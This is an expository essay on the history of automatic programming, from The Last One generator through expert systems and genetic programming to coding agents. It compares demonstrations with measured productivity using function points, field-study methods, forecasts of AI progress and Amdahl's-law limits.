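# Automatic programming from 1981 to 2026: what was demonstrated and what was measured in use

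## Four generations of automatic programming and how their results are measured

Automatic programming means producing a working program from a description that is easier to write than the program itself. Since the early 1980s, people have presented four technologies as ways to do this: program generators, expert systems, genetic programming and, now, coding agents, which run on large language models. All four impressed audiences in demonstrations, where the presenters had chosen or prepared the work. In deployment, the makers no longer choose the work, and the people who use the tool every day have to answer for the result. The tools have often changed working life less than those audiences expected, partly because of what each tool leaves for its user to do and partly because of what people counted when they judged its effect.

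### How each technology produces a program

A program generator turns menu choices, forms or diagrams into program code. *The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981) describes how a British generator of the same name does this. The user first defines the files, giving the name, size and type of every field in a record. The user then builds the design line by line from menus with entries such as "Input from console". The design for a sales program might open a customer file and a transaction file, look up a customer by number, multiply quantity by price, add tax, update both files, and repeat until the operator answers "no". The generator prompts the user for missing details, such as which fields the operator will type in, which one is the search key, and what the arithmetic is. It also checks the design for completeness and logic before writing the code, according to *Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt,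 1981). The user therefore supplies all of the program's logic and is spared only the work of writing it in a programming language.

Generators belonged to a larger group of business tools that flourished in the 1980s. A fourth-generation language (4GL) let programmers write in one statement what took many in COBOL, the usual language of business systems. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools supported design and often generated code from it. The market research report *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (INPUT, 1985) judged that 4GLs were at their most overrated and would soon be undervalued.

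Expert systems were also prominent in that decade. Specialists supply a large collection of if-then rules instead of writing out the steps of the task in order, and the computer works out at each moment which rule applies. R1, a system for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, took a customer's order for a VAX computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. Its working memory holds facts about the order and the half-finished configuration (McDermott, 1980). On each cycle, the system finds every rule whose conditions match those facts and applies one of them, which changes the facts for the next cycle. Roughly, one rule is that if the current job is to place modules, the module is a certain terminal interface with no panel space yet, and a suitable slot is free, then the system goes on to check the panel space. In June 1980, R1 had 772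 rules and descriptions of 420 components.

*The Formative Years* recounts how McDermott collected this knowledge. He wrote a first version of the system from two manuals and several days of tuition, then showed its output to specialists and changed or added rules in response to their complaints. The system's knowledge tripled in the process. Users of this technology must therefore supply expertise a piece at a time, and more of it whenever the products change.

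Genetic programming is a search. It varies and recombines candidate programs and keeps those that score best on given cases. Koza (1997), in *Genetic Programming*, presented it as a route to automatic programming, and by then the field had an annual conference of its own. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, list five things that the user must provide: the inputs and constants a program may contain, the operations it may use, a fitness measure that scores each candidate, settings such as the population size, and a rule for stopping. Their example is a program whose output should equal *x*² + *x* + 1 for *x* between −1 and 1. The ingredients are *x*, numerical constants and the four arithmetic operations, with a special rule so that division by zero does not halt the run. The computer generates a population of random programs, runs each one, and gives the better ones a higher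 chance of becoming parents. In crossover, two parents exchange randomly chosen parts. Koza's illustration starts from

0.234*z* + *x* − 0.789 and *zy*(*y* + 0.314*z*).

If 0.234*z* and the bracketed expression change places, the offspring are

*y* + 0.314*z* + *x* − 0.789 and 0.234*z*²*y*.

Most offspring are no better than their parents, but selection over many generations can produce a program that solves the problem, at least approximately. The programmer specifies what the program should do only through the fitness measure, without describing the steps of the solution.

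A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to complete a task. The model is trained on a very large body of text and code, and it produces only text. Software around it carries out the commands in that text, such as opening a file or running the tests, and adds the results to the model's input. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit. The user supplies a request in ordinary language, access to the existing code and, preferably, a test suite (automatic checks that the program must pass). The user must also judge the result. Language-model tools that completed a programmer's code spread from 2021, and agents have been prominent since about 2024.

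All four generations use a specification, a statement of what the program must do, written as menu choices, rules, scored cases or a paragraph of English. Over the four decades, specifications have become much easier to write, but also easier to leave incomplete. A menu-driven generator stops at a blank until the user fills it, whereas an agent can fill it with a plausible guess that may go unnoticed.

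### From a request to software in use

When a wholesaler wants a system for customers' orders, work begins with requirements, such as who may buy on credit and what should happen when an item is out of stock. Design determines the screens, the files and how the program is divided into parts. Coding turns the design into a program. Testing starts with the separate parts and ends with the whole system. In review, another person reads the code and asks for changes. Many projects now do this through a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague examines and, if satisfied, merges into the project. Release gives users the new version. They may need training, and their old records may need conversion. Upkeep then continues for as long as the system is in use.

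*Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, a guideline Albrecht drafted for IBM in 1983, includes a worksheet for recording effort on a project. The worksheet lists twelve standard tasks, from project management to file conversion, and coding is one of them. Maintenance has a separate worksheet. The number of tasks does not indicate coding's share of the hours, but INPUT put programming and testing together at only about 15% of a system's life-cycle cost.

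A tool can speed up one of these stages without changing the others, or it can shift work between them, for instance when quick coding from a vague design leads to five years of repairs. Albrecht asked IBM's sites to record how experienced the team was with each tool and whether the tool could apply to less than one third of the effort, one to two thirds, or more. He contrasted a mature tool that could influence all the work on a project with a new one that might affect a tenth of it. Demonstrations seldom include this information.

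### What the measures count

Productivity is output divided by effort, and most of the difficulty is in measuring output. The simplest measure is lines of code, which are easy to count, but the number depends heavily on the programming language. Sommerville (2008), in *Cross-language productivity comparisons*, imagines a system that needs 5,000 lines in assembly language, which stays close to the machine's own instructions, or 1,500 lines in the higher-level language C. The assembly version takes 28 weeks and the C version 20. At four weeks to the month, the assembly programmer writes 714 lines a month and the C programmer 300, so the assembly project appears more productive even though it takes longer and costs more. The consultant Capers Jones also objects, in *Read About the Universal Software Metric*, that lines of code cannot be used to evaluate requirements, design or user documentation.

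Function points, which Albrecht introduced in 1979 according to IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis*, measure size by what a program does for its users. The analyst counts five kinds of item: inputs, outputs, internal files, files shared with other applications, and inquiries. Each item gets a weight according to its kind and complexity. In Albrecht's 1983 scheme an input scores 3, 4 or 6 and an internal file 7, 10 or 15. The sum, *FC*, then goes through an adjustment:

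*FP* = *FC* × (0.65 + 0.01 × *PC*)

Here *PC* is the sum of fourteen scores, each from 0 to 5, for characteristics such as transaction rate and ease of installation. The adjustment can therefore lower or raise the count by up to 35%.

Albrecht wanted a measure that would stay fair when a site adopted high-level languages or code generators, so the count does not depend on how the program works internally. It includes only what users asked for. If a tool automatically provides updates for every file and the users required three, the analyst counts three. Time that users spend on design is included in the total effort, because otherwise a tool that moves work from programmers to users would appear to eliminate that work.

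The wholesaler's system, with invented figures, shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose it has 8 inputs, 5 outputs, 4 internal files, 1 shared file and 4 inquiries, all of average complexity. Albrecht's weights give 32 + 25 + 40 + 7 + 16 = 120. If the fourteen scores add up to 35, the adjustment is exactly 1 and the system has 120 function points. A team writing it by hand takes ten work-months. With a generator that produces long-winded code, the team still takes ten, because the month and a half it saves on coding goes to reading and testing the longer program. With a compact 4GL that suits the job, the team takes five work-months.

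| How the team builds the system | Lines of code | Work-months | Lines per month | Function points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8,000 | 10 | 800 | 12 |
| With the long-winded generator | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 12 |
| With the compact 4GL | 4,000 | 5 | 800 | 24 |

A manager who counts only lines of code would buy the generator and see no benefit in the 4GL, even though the 4GL has halved the work and the generator has made no difference to the wholesaler.

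Function points have weaknesses too. The count depends on how a person classifies each item, and a repair that doesn't change the functions adds nothing to it, however much users needed the repair. *An Empirical Test of Object-Based Output Measurement Metrics* (1991) called for re-examining existing measures, including function points, in projects that use CASE tools, and introduced an alternative count called object points.

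Recent work on AI tools relies more on task time, merged pull requests and releases. Task time is how long a person takes to finish a defined piece of work. It is easy to interpret if everyone agrees on what "finished" means, but it leaves out faults discovered later. Merged pull requests are changes that passed review, so they are better evidence of useful work than lines of code. But one request may correct a spelling mistake while another replaces a payment system, and a team can double its count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Releases come closest to what users receive, but they are infrequent and vary in size, and some teams release whatever is ready on fixed dates.

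These measures apply to different levels of an organisation, which is one reason honest reports about the same tool can disagree. INPUT distinguished the performance of the hardware and software, a person at a machine, a work group and the whole institution, and warned that a gain at one level may come with a loss at another. For example, task time measures the performance of the person at the machine. A programmer may finish each task sooner while changes pile up for the colleagues who have to review them.

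### What each kind of study can establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Because every tool gets the same tasks, benchmarks are good for comparing tools with each other, or this year's version with last year's. But someone has already selected the task, described it and decided what counts as a solution, which can be a large part of the job in a company. The score is also only as reliable as the automatic check, and the tasks or their solutions may have been in a language model's training data. A high score shows that a tool can do that kind of work under those conditions, but doesn't measure how many hours it would save.

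A randomized trial assigns the tool to people or tasks at random. If there are enough of them, the groups with and without the tool will be similar in skill and difficulty, so a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the tool. This is the strongest available evidence of cause and effect, but it applies only to the people, tasks and version of the tool in the trial. A trial that lasts an afternoon cannot measure the work of maintaining the code. A trial within one team can also overstate the tool's benefit if people with the tool produce more code and those without it have to review the extra, because the reviewing slows the comparison group.

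Researchers often cannot assign a tool at random, so they turn to a field study, which measures real work in the organisations or projects where people do it. A difference-in-differences study compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Suppose that teams that adopt an agent go from 20 merged pull requests a month to 26, while other teams go from 20 to 23. The estimated effect is (26 − 20) − (23 − 20), or 3 a month, because the other teams' increase is used as an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. The method can follow thousands of projects for months or years, on work that the researchers did not choose. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption fails if, say, teams adopt an agent just as they hire more people or start on a big new product. Researchers usually check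 whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Similar trends make the assumption more plausible, but this check cannot detect hiring or other changes that happen at the same time as adoption.

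## The view that demonstrations show what tools will soon do everywhere

Optimists about automatic programming generally accept that a tool does less in ordinary use than in its makers' demonstrations, but they regard the difference as a delay. They think a successful demonstration shows that the tool can do the work, and that what remains is to finish the product, train people and reorganise the work around it. Enthusiasts made this case for a program generator from Somerset in 1981 and make it now for coding agents.

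### The Last One

Software suppliers had quoted David James, who had worked on an artificial intelligence program, and Scotty Bambury, who ran a tyre company, prices they thought absurd for changing their software. Together they set out to make a computer do that work itself. James said he called their program The Last One because nobody would need to write another after it.

Tebbutt, who edited the magazine *Personal Computer World*, went to see it after a phone call in November 1980. The user built a design, or "flowchart", from menus and answered questions about it. The generator then wrote two versions of the program, one with the user's structure and one rearranged for efficiency, tested both and saved the better one. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw were 100 to 200 lines long and took five or six minutes to generate. In a conference paper the following April, Tebbutt gave the speed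 as about 100 lines of BASIC in five minutes on James's machine, which had a hard disk, and warned that floppy disks or cassettes would be slower.

Tebbutt called the programs "absolutely bug free", meaning that any failure would come from a fault in the logic of the user's design. If a wholesaler's clerk mistakenly designed a program to add tax before deducting a discount, the generator would correctly turn that design into code, and every discounted invoice would be wrong. The five minutes also began only when the user had finished keying in the design.

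Nobody could yet buy the product. James's first six versions assembled programs from ready-written modules, and the version that generated true BASIC code was about two months old when Tebbutt first heard of it. By April James was working on a ninth version, which included changes that computer professionals had suggested, and he had money from the British government to get it running on a popular microcomputer. The two manuals were still plans. Tebbutt nevertheless expected versions for all the popular machines within months. He hoped the system would eventually question users about their needs and design the files and programs itself.

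His forecast for the industry was milder than the product's name suggested. He expected "a change of emphasis" rather than a revolution. He thought pure coders would have to change jobs, but that cheaper software would attract so many new customers that employment would grow. He also thought the product suited system designers and analysts best, since other users would first have to learn a more disciplined way of working.

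The company released The Last One later in 1981. It was useful for some kinds of business program, and within a few years several similar generators were on sale, though they were little help for writing games or word processors. By June 1999 the product was "no longer around", according to a short note in the journal *Work Study*. Its writer considered a conspiracy by rival suppliers as an explanation, but settled on hype. Tebbutt had been right that the generator could write working programs, and the later products show that such tools could find buyers, but neither fact brought the end of programming any closer.

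### Applications built by their users

The consultant James Martin (1982) argued more broadly in *Application development without programmers* that people in business departments could use the new high-level tools to build many of their own systems.

Some companies were already trying this. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1981) described how three support staff at the headquarters of a company called Dart introduced FOCUS, a 4GL for queries and reports. They connected it to the company's database, wrote twenty standard report programs and installed terminals in the departments. Then they trained selected users over three mornings and an afternoon. At the end, the users ran the standard reports and each created a new one. This deployment supports Martin's view, because people who were not programmers went on to use the tool on their own. But the support staff had chosen users with computer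 experience and remained available to help them.

EDP Analyzer (1983) describes a less favourable case. A team of users had built several small systems for their own department with tools from their company's Information Center, a service that helped staff do their own computing. They then began a larger system for analysing accounts. The coding was still easy, but the project was harder than they expected. They had not anticipated the need for data security, and the internal auditors and the data processing department had to examine the system because it might one day bill customers directly. A better code generator would not have shortened the audit, although the team would know to expect one next time.

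Other forecasters of the time expected programmers to remain and their tools to improve. In *The Future of Programming*, Wasserman and Gutz (1982) predicted that by 1987 software tools would support the whole life of a system, be compatible with each other and be adaptable to their users.

In *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Robert Balzer (1973) hoped that people would one day describe a problem in the terms of their own field and leave the rest to the machine. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) defined the task more broadly than compiling, which translates a program from the language people write into instructions the machine can run. He wrote that automatic programming also needs a way to acquire the high-level specification.

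Balzer's definition partly supports the optimists. The Last One and FOCUS needed a specification in their own menus or statements, whereas a coding agent accepts a paragraph of ordinary English and can ask questions about it, which is close to what Balzer wanted in 1973. His definition also sets a harder test for demonstrations. If the presenter has prepared a clear request, the audience sees it translated into code but learns little about how well the tool would have obtained that request from a busy wholesaler.

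### Amodei's forecast of who would write the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made two predictions in a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months, or by March 2026.

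Amodei argued from a trend, which makes his case stronger than one based on a single striking performance. He said that language models could barely produce a coherent paragraph in 2019. More computation and data had since made them better at all kinds of mental work, and he expected this to continue. He was 70 or 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. While people still did this work, AI would make them more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over those "little islands" too.

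In January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged that Amodei's 90% forecast had turned out largely true at Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, lists it as missed. Both verdicts can be correct, because Amodei never said whose code he meant. Anthropic's programmers work on real products and are responsible for them, so their experience is stronger evidence than a demonstration. But they work for the company that makes the tool, so a bank or hospital cannot assume its own staff would get the same results. Neither source gives a figure for the whole industry.

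Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. Suppose a team used to write 8,000 lines a month. If an agent now writes 7,200 of those lines and the programmers write 800, AI's share is 90% and people write a tenth of what they did before. If the programmers still write 8,000 lines and the agent adds 72,000 more, AI's share is also 90%, but people write as much as before. The forecast would be true in both cases because it is about where code comes from. A forecast about productivity would need a separate measure, such as hours or function points.

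Amodei himself distinguishes between what AI can do and how quickly people adopt it. *Fortune* reported that he expects human-level AI to spread through society gradually, which is why he forecasts that it will displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years rather than all of them at once.

### From one success to general use

Optimists reason that if a tool has written a working stock-control program once, such a tool is possible. That is true, but one success does not establish how often the tool succeeds. A tool that fails nineteen times in twenty can still give a flawless demonstration if its presenters choose the one case that works. Optimists answer that rare successes tend to become common, and recent AI gives them good evidence. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over roughly the course of 2025, according to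 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7%.

Compilers are a precedent for this view. In the 1950s people used the term "automatic programming" for software that translated formulas and English-like statements into machine instructions. Such software is now called a compiler, and it came into wide use. Wegner (1976), in *Programming Languages*, traced the subject's first 25 years through thirty milestones, and the first thirteen are mainly languages of the 1950s and 1960s such as Fortran and COBOL. By 1981 high-level languages were so ordinary that James described the BASIC his generator produced as program code, and "automatic programming" no longer referred to compilers. A history of "automatic programming" will therefore show too many failures, because people stop using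 the term for whatever succeeds.

Optimists chose compilers as their precedent, though, knowing that compilers had succeeded. A compiler accepts any program in its language, and programmers can normally rely on its output without reading it. The Last One covered a much narrower range of work. A coding agent covers an enormous range, but somebody still has to judge what it produces. Compilers also kept programmers in work, writing Fortran instead of machine instructions, and there were soon far more of them. The precedent therefore supports the claim that a useful tool will spread, but not the claim that programming will disappear.

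The optimists explain the delay in benefits with what the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A technology with many uses benefits firms only after they have also invested in training, new procedures and reorganisation. That work takes up people's time immediately, but statisticians mostly do not count its results as output, so measured productivity grows more slowly than actual productivity, or even falls. When the investment later raises output, measured growth is too high because the accounts left the investment out. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a letter J.

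The economists were writing about whole economies, but the same thing can happen in one department. Suppose, with invented figures, that a department has 100 work-months a year and delivers 12 function points per work-month. It buys a tool that raises this to 15 for each work-month spent building software, but in the first year training and new procedures take a quarter of everyone's time.

| Year | Work-months building software | Work-months on training and new procedures | Function points delivered | Function points per work-month overall |
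|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 12 |
| First | 75 | 25 | 1,125 | 11.25 |
| Second | 95 | 5 | 1,425 | 14.25 |
| Third | 100 | 0 | 1,500 | 15 |

A study that stopped after one year would report a 6% loss from a tool that eventually raises productivity by 25%. A similar delay occurred in practice at the investment bank First Boston, which saw its gains from a CASE tool in the second year.

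Lastly, optimists argue that demonstrations show the near future better than field studies, which describe the past. A careful field study takes months to run and more months to analyse, and the tool may change in the meantime. For example, the research organisation METR ran its first trial of experienced developers with tools from early 2025, and newer models were available by the time it published.

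This last point is hard to reconcile with the J-curve. If firms need years to reorganise around a tool and the tool changes every few months, some of the reorganisation may be obsolete before it brings any benefit. Optimists have to assume that most of what people learn with one version carries over to the next. That is plausible for the habit of writing clear requests, but less so for a review procedure designed around one model's typical mistakes. A newer tool also makes an old study irrelevant only if the tool improves on whatever held people back in that study. For example, the team in the 1983 *EDP Analyzer* case would have had to deal with the same auditors whichever version of its software it used.

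### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Optimists have a much better record on recent AI than on products like The Last One, which sceptics often treat as settling the matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the least accurate, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, forecast a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

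Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen. For the outer limit of Amodei's 90% forecast, the rule gives a date between September 2025 and September 2026, and Fortune's verdict on Anthropic falls within that range. AI Forecast Ledger shows a much worse record, with one success among five settled forecasts, but it collects the loudest predictions it can find and counts those that come true late as misses.

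Other reviews found smaller errors. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, people predicted scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests computer security skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, one of the most aggressive in circulation. They found that progress on the quantities they had predicted ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%, which means that a year of predicted progress took about sixteen months.

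These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI demonstrations are mostly hype. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because most of the forecasts concern what models can do under test. Todd also compared revenue with forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. That revenue is evidence that customers find the tools worth paying for, a test that an unfinished generator in Somerset never had to pass, but it doesn't measure how many hours the customers saved. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Kokotajlo had published a forecast of 2026 years earlier, and its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo also considers the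 economy harder to predict than technology, and how firms reorganise is an economic question.

### What would count against the argument

If the gap between demonstration and use is only a delay, its size depends on how fast tools improve and how long the delay lasts. Suppose the best demonstrated performance on some measure grows by a factor *g* each year, and ordinary users reach the same level *L* years later. Demonstrations will then always be ahead by a factor of

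*g*^*L*.

If performance doubles every year and reaches users two years after it is demonstrated, demonstrated results are 2² = 4 times as good as users' results. The ratio stays at 4 as long as those conditions hold, even though users' results also double every year. A persistent gap is therefore compatible with the optimists' view, and faster progress makes it larger if the delay stays the same.

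The view would be hard to defend if demonstrations kept improving while results in ordinary work stayed flat. Researchers can test this by measuring the same kind of work with successive versions of a tool. They can also follow one group of adopters for several years, because a J-curve should turn upwards once training and reorganisation are over. Young companies have few old procedures to replace, so they should benefit sooner than established firms. If they don't, reorganisation is probably not the main obstacle.

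Without a time limit, supporters can excuse any disappointment by asking for another year or another version. Eighteen years was long enough to judge The Last One. Amodei has given a much shorter limit for coding agents. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, he said that some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and now edited what models wrote. He suggested that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, or up to two years later if his forecasts run as late as Todd's rule allows. Testing this forecast will require trials on complete jobs, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and records from companies that do not make the tools, rather than a count of AI-written code.

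## The view that writing code is the smaller part of the job

In the mid-1980s several computer scientists argued that even a perfect code-writing tool would disappoint, because most of the effort in software goes into work other than writing code. They were writing about program generators and expert systems, but their argument depends on what software work consists of, so it also applies to coding agents. It also gives a simple formula for the largest possible gain from faster coding.

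### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in what the program has to do, and accidental ones, which come from how people currently produce programs, for example with awkward languages or slow machines. If a wholesaler wants an order system, someone has to decide whether a customer who is over the credit limit may still pay cash, whatever language the programmers use. That decision is an essential difficulty, while the number of statements needed to open the customer file is an accidental one.

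Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part is hard. Software is complex because its parts are all different and affect each other. It must conform to arbitrary rules set by other institutions and systems. People keep asking successful programs to do new things. Software also has no natural shape that a designer could draw the way an architect draws a floor plan.

Brooks thought that the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, because programmers no longer had to think about the machine's registers and bits. Once an advance of this kind has removed a difficulty, it can't produce any further gain.

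Brooks therefore predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, but he expected many smaller innovations to add up to a tenfold gain. His decade ended in 1996, so coding agents can't disprove the forecast, but they do test the reasoning behind it.

Even a tool that eliminated every accidental task would make the job ten times faster only if those tasks took at least nine tenths of the effort, because the rest of the work would remain. Brooks thought conceptual work already took most of the time, but he presented this as a belief, not a measurement.

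Brooks accepted that program generators worked well for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts know which method suits which case. He could not imagine how this would extend to ordinary software. Coding agents have since proved him wrong about that, because they write most kinds of program from a description. But he also held that the hard part is "deciding what to say, not saying it", and coding agents still need a description to work from.

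### Parnas and Naur on specifications and understanding

David Parnas resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American defence against nuclear missiles. He explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). One essay deals with automatic programming. The oldest paper Parnas knew on the subject dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. In it, Saul Gorn proposed that programmers write short codes and let the computer punch the holes. The term was later applied to compilers, and Parnas concluded from this history that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

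Parnas agreed with the optimists that better languages helped, but said that people still had to write programs in them. If a specification describes the steps of the solution, writing it is programming. If it describes only the result, the computer has to find a method, and Parnas expected the resulting programs to be very inefficient. He also found that people make mistakes in such specifications, as they do in programs. For missile defence, nobody had enough information to write a trustworthy specification.

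Coding agents have largely removed the inefficiency, because they can usually find a reasonable way to produce a described result. They still have to ask or guess about decisions nobody has made, such as the wholesaler's missing credit rule.

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding, which he called a theory, and that the program text is a by-product. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real activity it supports, justify the way it is written, and see how best to change it.

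Naur's main example was a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the program text, full documentation and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, instead of using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

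Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that a new team cannot recover the theory from documents alone. By his definition, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied would be dead from the start. But his evidence was two cases from experience, and neither team had a tool that could read the whole program and answer questions about it. An agent can do that, but it cannot recover reasons that nobody recorded.

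### Rich and Waters on the ideal system

In *Automatic Programming* (1988), Rich and Waters set out to correct common myths about the subject, which they revisited in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992). They began with what they called the "cocktail party" description. In this description, an end user writes a brief requirement for a program in any field, and a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program without human help.

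The description assumes that such a system needs no knowledge of the user's field. Rich and Waters answered with the example of a company that wants new accounting software. A manager makes a vague request, an accountant turns it into detailed requirements, a systems analyst who knows both subjects writes the specification, and a programmer writes the code. In this chain, a person who knows nothing about programming never deals with one who knows nothing about accounting. The manager can be brief only because the accountant knows enough to fill the gaps.

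They also considered it a myth that one system could serve end users directly, cover every field and run without help, since it would have to be an expert in everything. They saw no sign that artificial intelligence was close to this, and observed that every existing approach gave up one of the three aims. Very high-level languages still needed programmers, generators for end users covered narrow fields, and programming assistants left part of the work to people. Of their objections, this one has become the least accurate. Language models contain a great deal of knowledge about accounting and most other fields, although someone still has to supply details such as how a particular company treats late payers.

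Contrary to another myth, requirements cannot be complete. For example, someone might specify that a cash machine should read a card, ask for a password and an amount, and pay out the money. This leaves out the layout of every screen, protection against fraud inside the bank, and what to do when the line to the central computer fails. The builder has to make sensible assumptions about all of these.

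Users begin with a vague idea, see a version, and change their minds, so the requirement is not settled before the system starts producing the program. They also want advice, for instance that a slightly looser requirement would allow a much faster program.

The last two myths are that there will be no more programming and that there will be no more large projects. Spreadsheets let office workers get results without programmers, but maintaining a complicated spreadsheet is much like maintaining a program. Rich and Waters expected people to use any gain in productivity to attempt even larger systems. They compared future tools to vacuum cleaners, which save a lot of effort but still need someone to push them, rather than to self-cleaning ovens.

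### The limit on the total gain

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and coding is a share *c* of it. If coding becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the coding takes *c*/*s* and the other work still takes 1 − *c*. The project as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

times faster. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. In a project of 100 hours with *c* = 0.3, doubling the speed of coding saves 15 hours. The remaining 85 hours make the project 100/85, or about 1.18, times faster. If coding took no time at all, 70 hours would remain, and the project would be about 1.43 times faster.

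| Coding's share of the work | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 16% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The bottom row is Brooks's threshold for a tenfold gain. The table also shows how an honest demonstration can mislead. An audience that watches an agent write code ten times faster may expect projects to finish in a tenth of the time, but a team with *c* = 0.3 would get only a 37% increase in speed.

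### Measured shares of coding

Surveys that divide work into narrow categories give the lowest shares of time for coding. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about the hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12%, and debugging took another 9%. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, which took place during a security drive at Microsoft. Data recorded in programmers' editing software give a similar share for coding. The *Global Code Time Report* gives a median of 46 minutes of coding on Fridays and 55 on Wednesdays, roughly a tenth of an eight-hour day.

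Broader definitions of coding give it a higher share of developers' time. Danshyna's *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding* (2025) reports that the research firm IDC found application development took 16% of developers' time in 2024. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* gives 32% for writing or improving code. The share passes 60% in a JetBrains survey, cited in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), that counts related work such as debugging and reorganising existing code as coding.

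Estimates can shift sharply even within one survey. BetaNews' *Low-code tools boost developer productivity* (2024) reports a survey in which coding fell from 43.4% of developers' time to 28.2% in a year, and it is hard to believe that the job itself changed that much. Individuals also differ widely. In *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021), developers spent an average of 18% of their time coding, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

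These figures describe a developer's week, but a project also takes the time of analysts, testers and customers. In 1985, INPUT put programming and testing at about 15% of the cost of a system over its whole life. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites a recent estimate of 25 to 35% by the consultants Bain. A value of 0.3 for *c* is therefore reasonable if it includes testing, but values from 0.1 to 0.6 are defensible and give limits from 1.1 to 2.5.

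None of these shares is the same as Brooks's accidental share. If a programmer settles the wholesaler's credit rule while typing, the time counts as coding, although the decision is essential work. An afternoon spent setting up a new computer is purely accidental work, but it does not count as coding.

### Agents that do more than write code

Supporters of coding agents reply that *c* is no longer only the share of coding. Agents also write tests, read requirements, look for faults and review other people's changes. When a tool speeds up several stages by different amounts, *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general form of the limit, in which each stage has a share *w* and its own speed-up *s*:

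1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

With invented figures for a project of 100 hours, the difference is large.

| Stage | Hours before | Times faster | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 20 | 1.25 | 16 |
| Coding | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Testing and debugging | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Review | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Meetings and other work | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 2.27 | 44 |

The project is now 2.27 times faster, compared with 1.37 times if the agent speeds up only the coding. Of the 44 hours that remain, 31 go to requirements, design, meetings and other work, as Brooks would expect.

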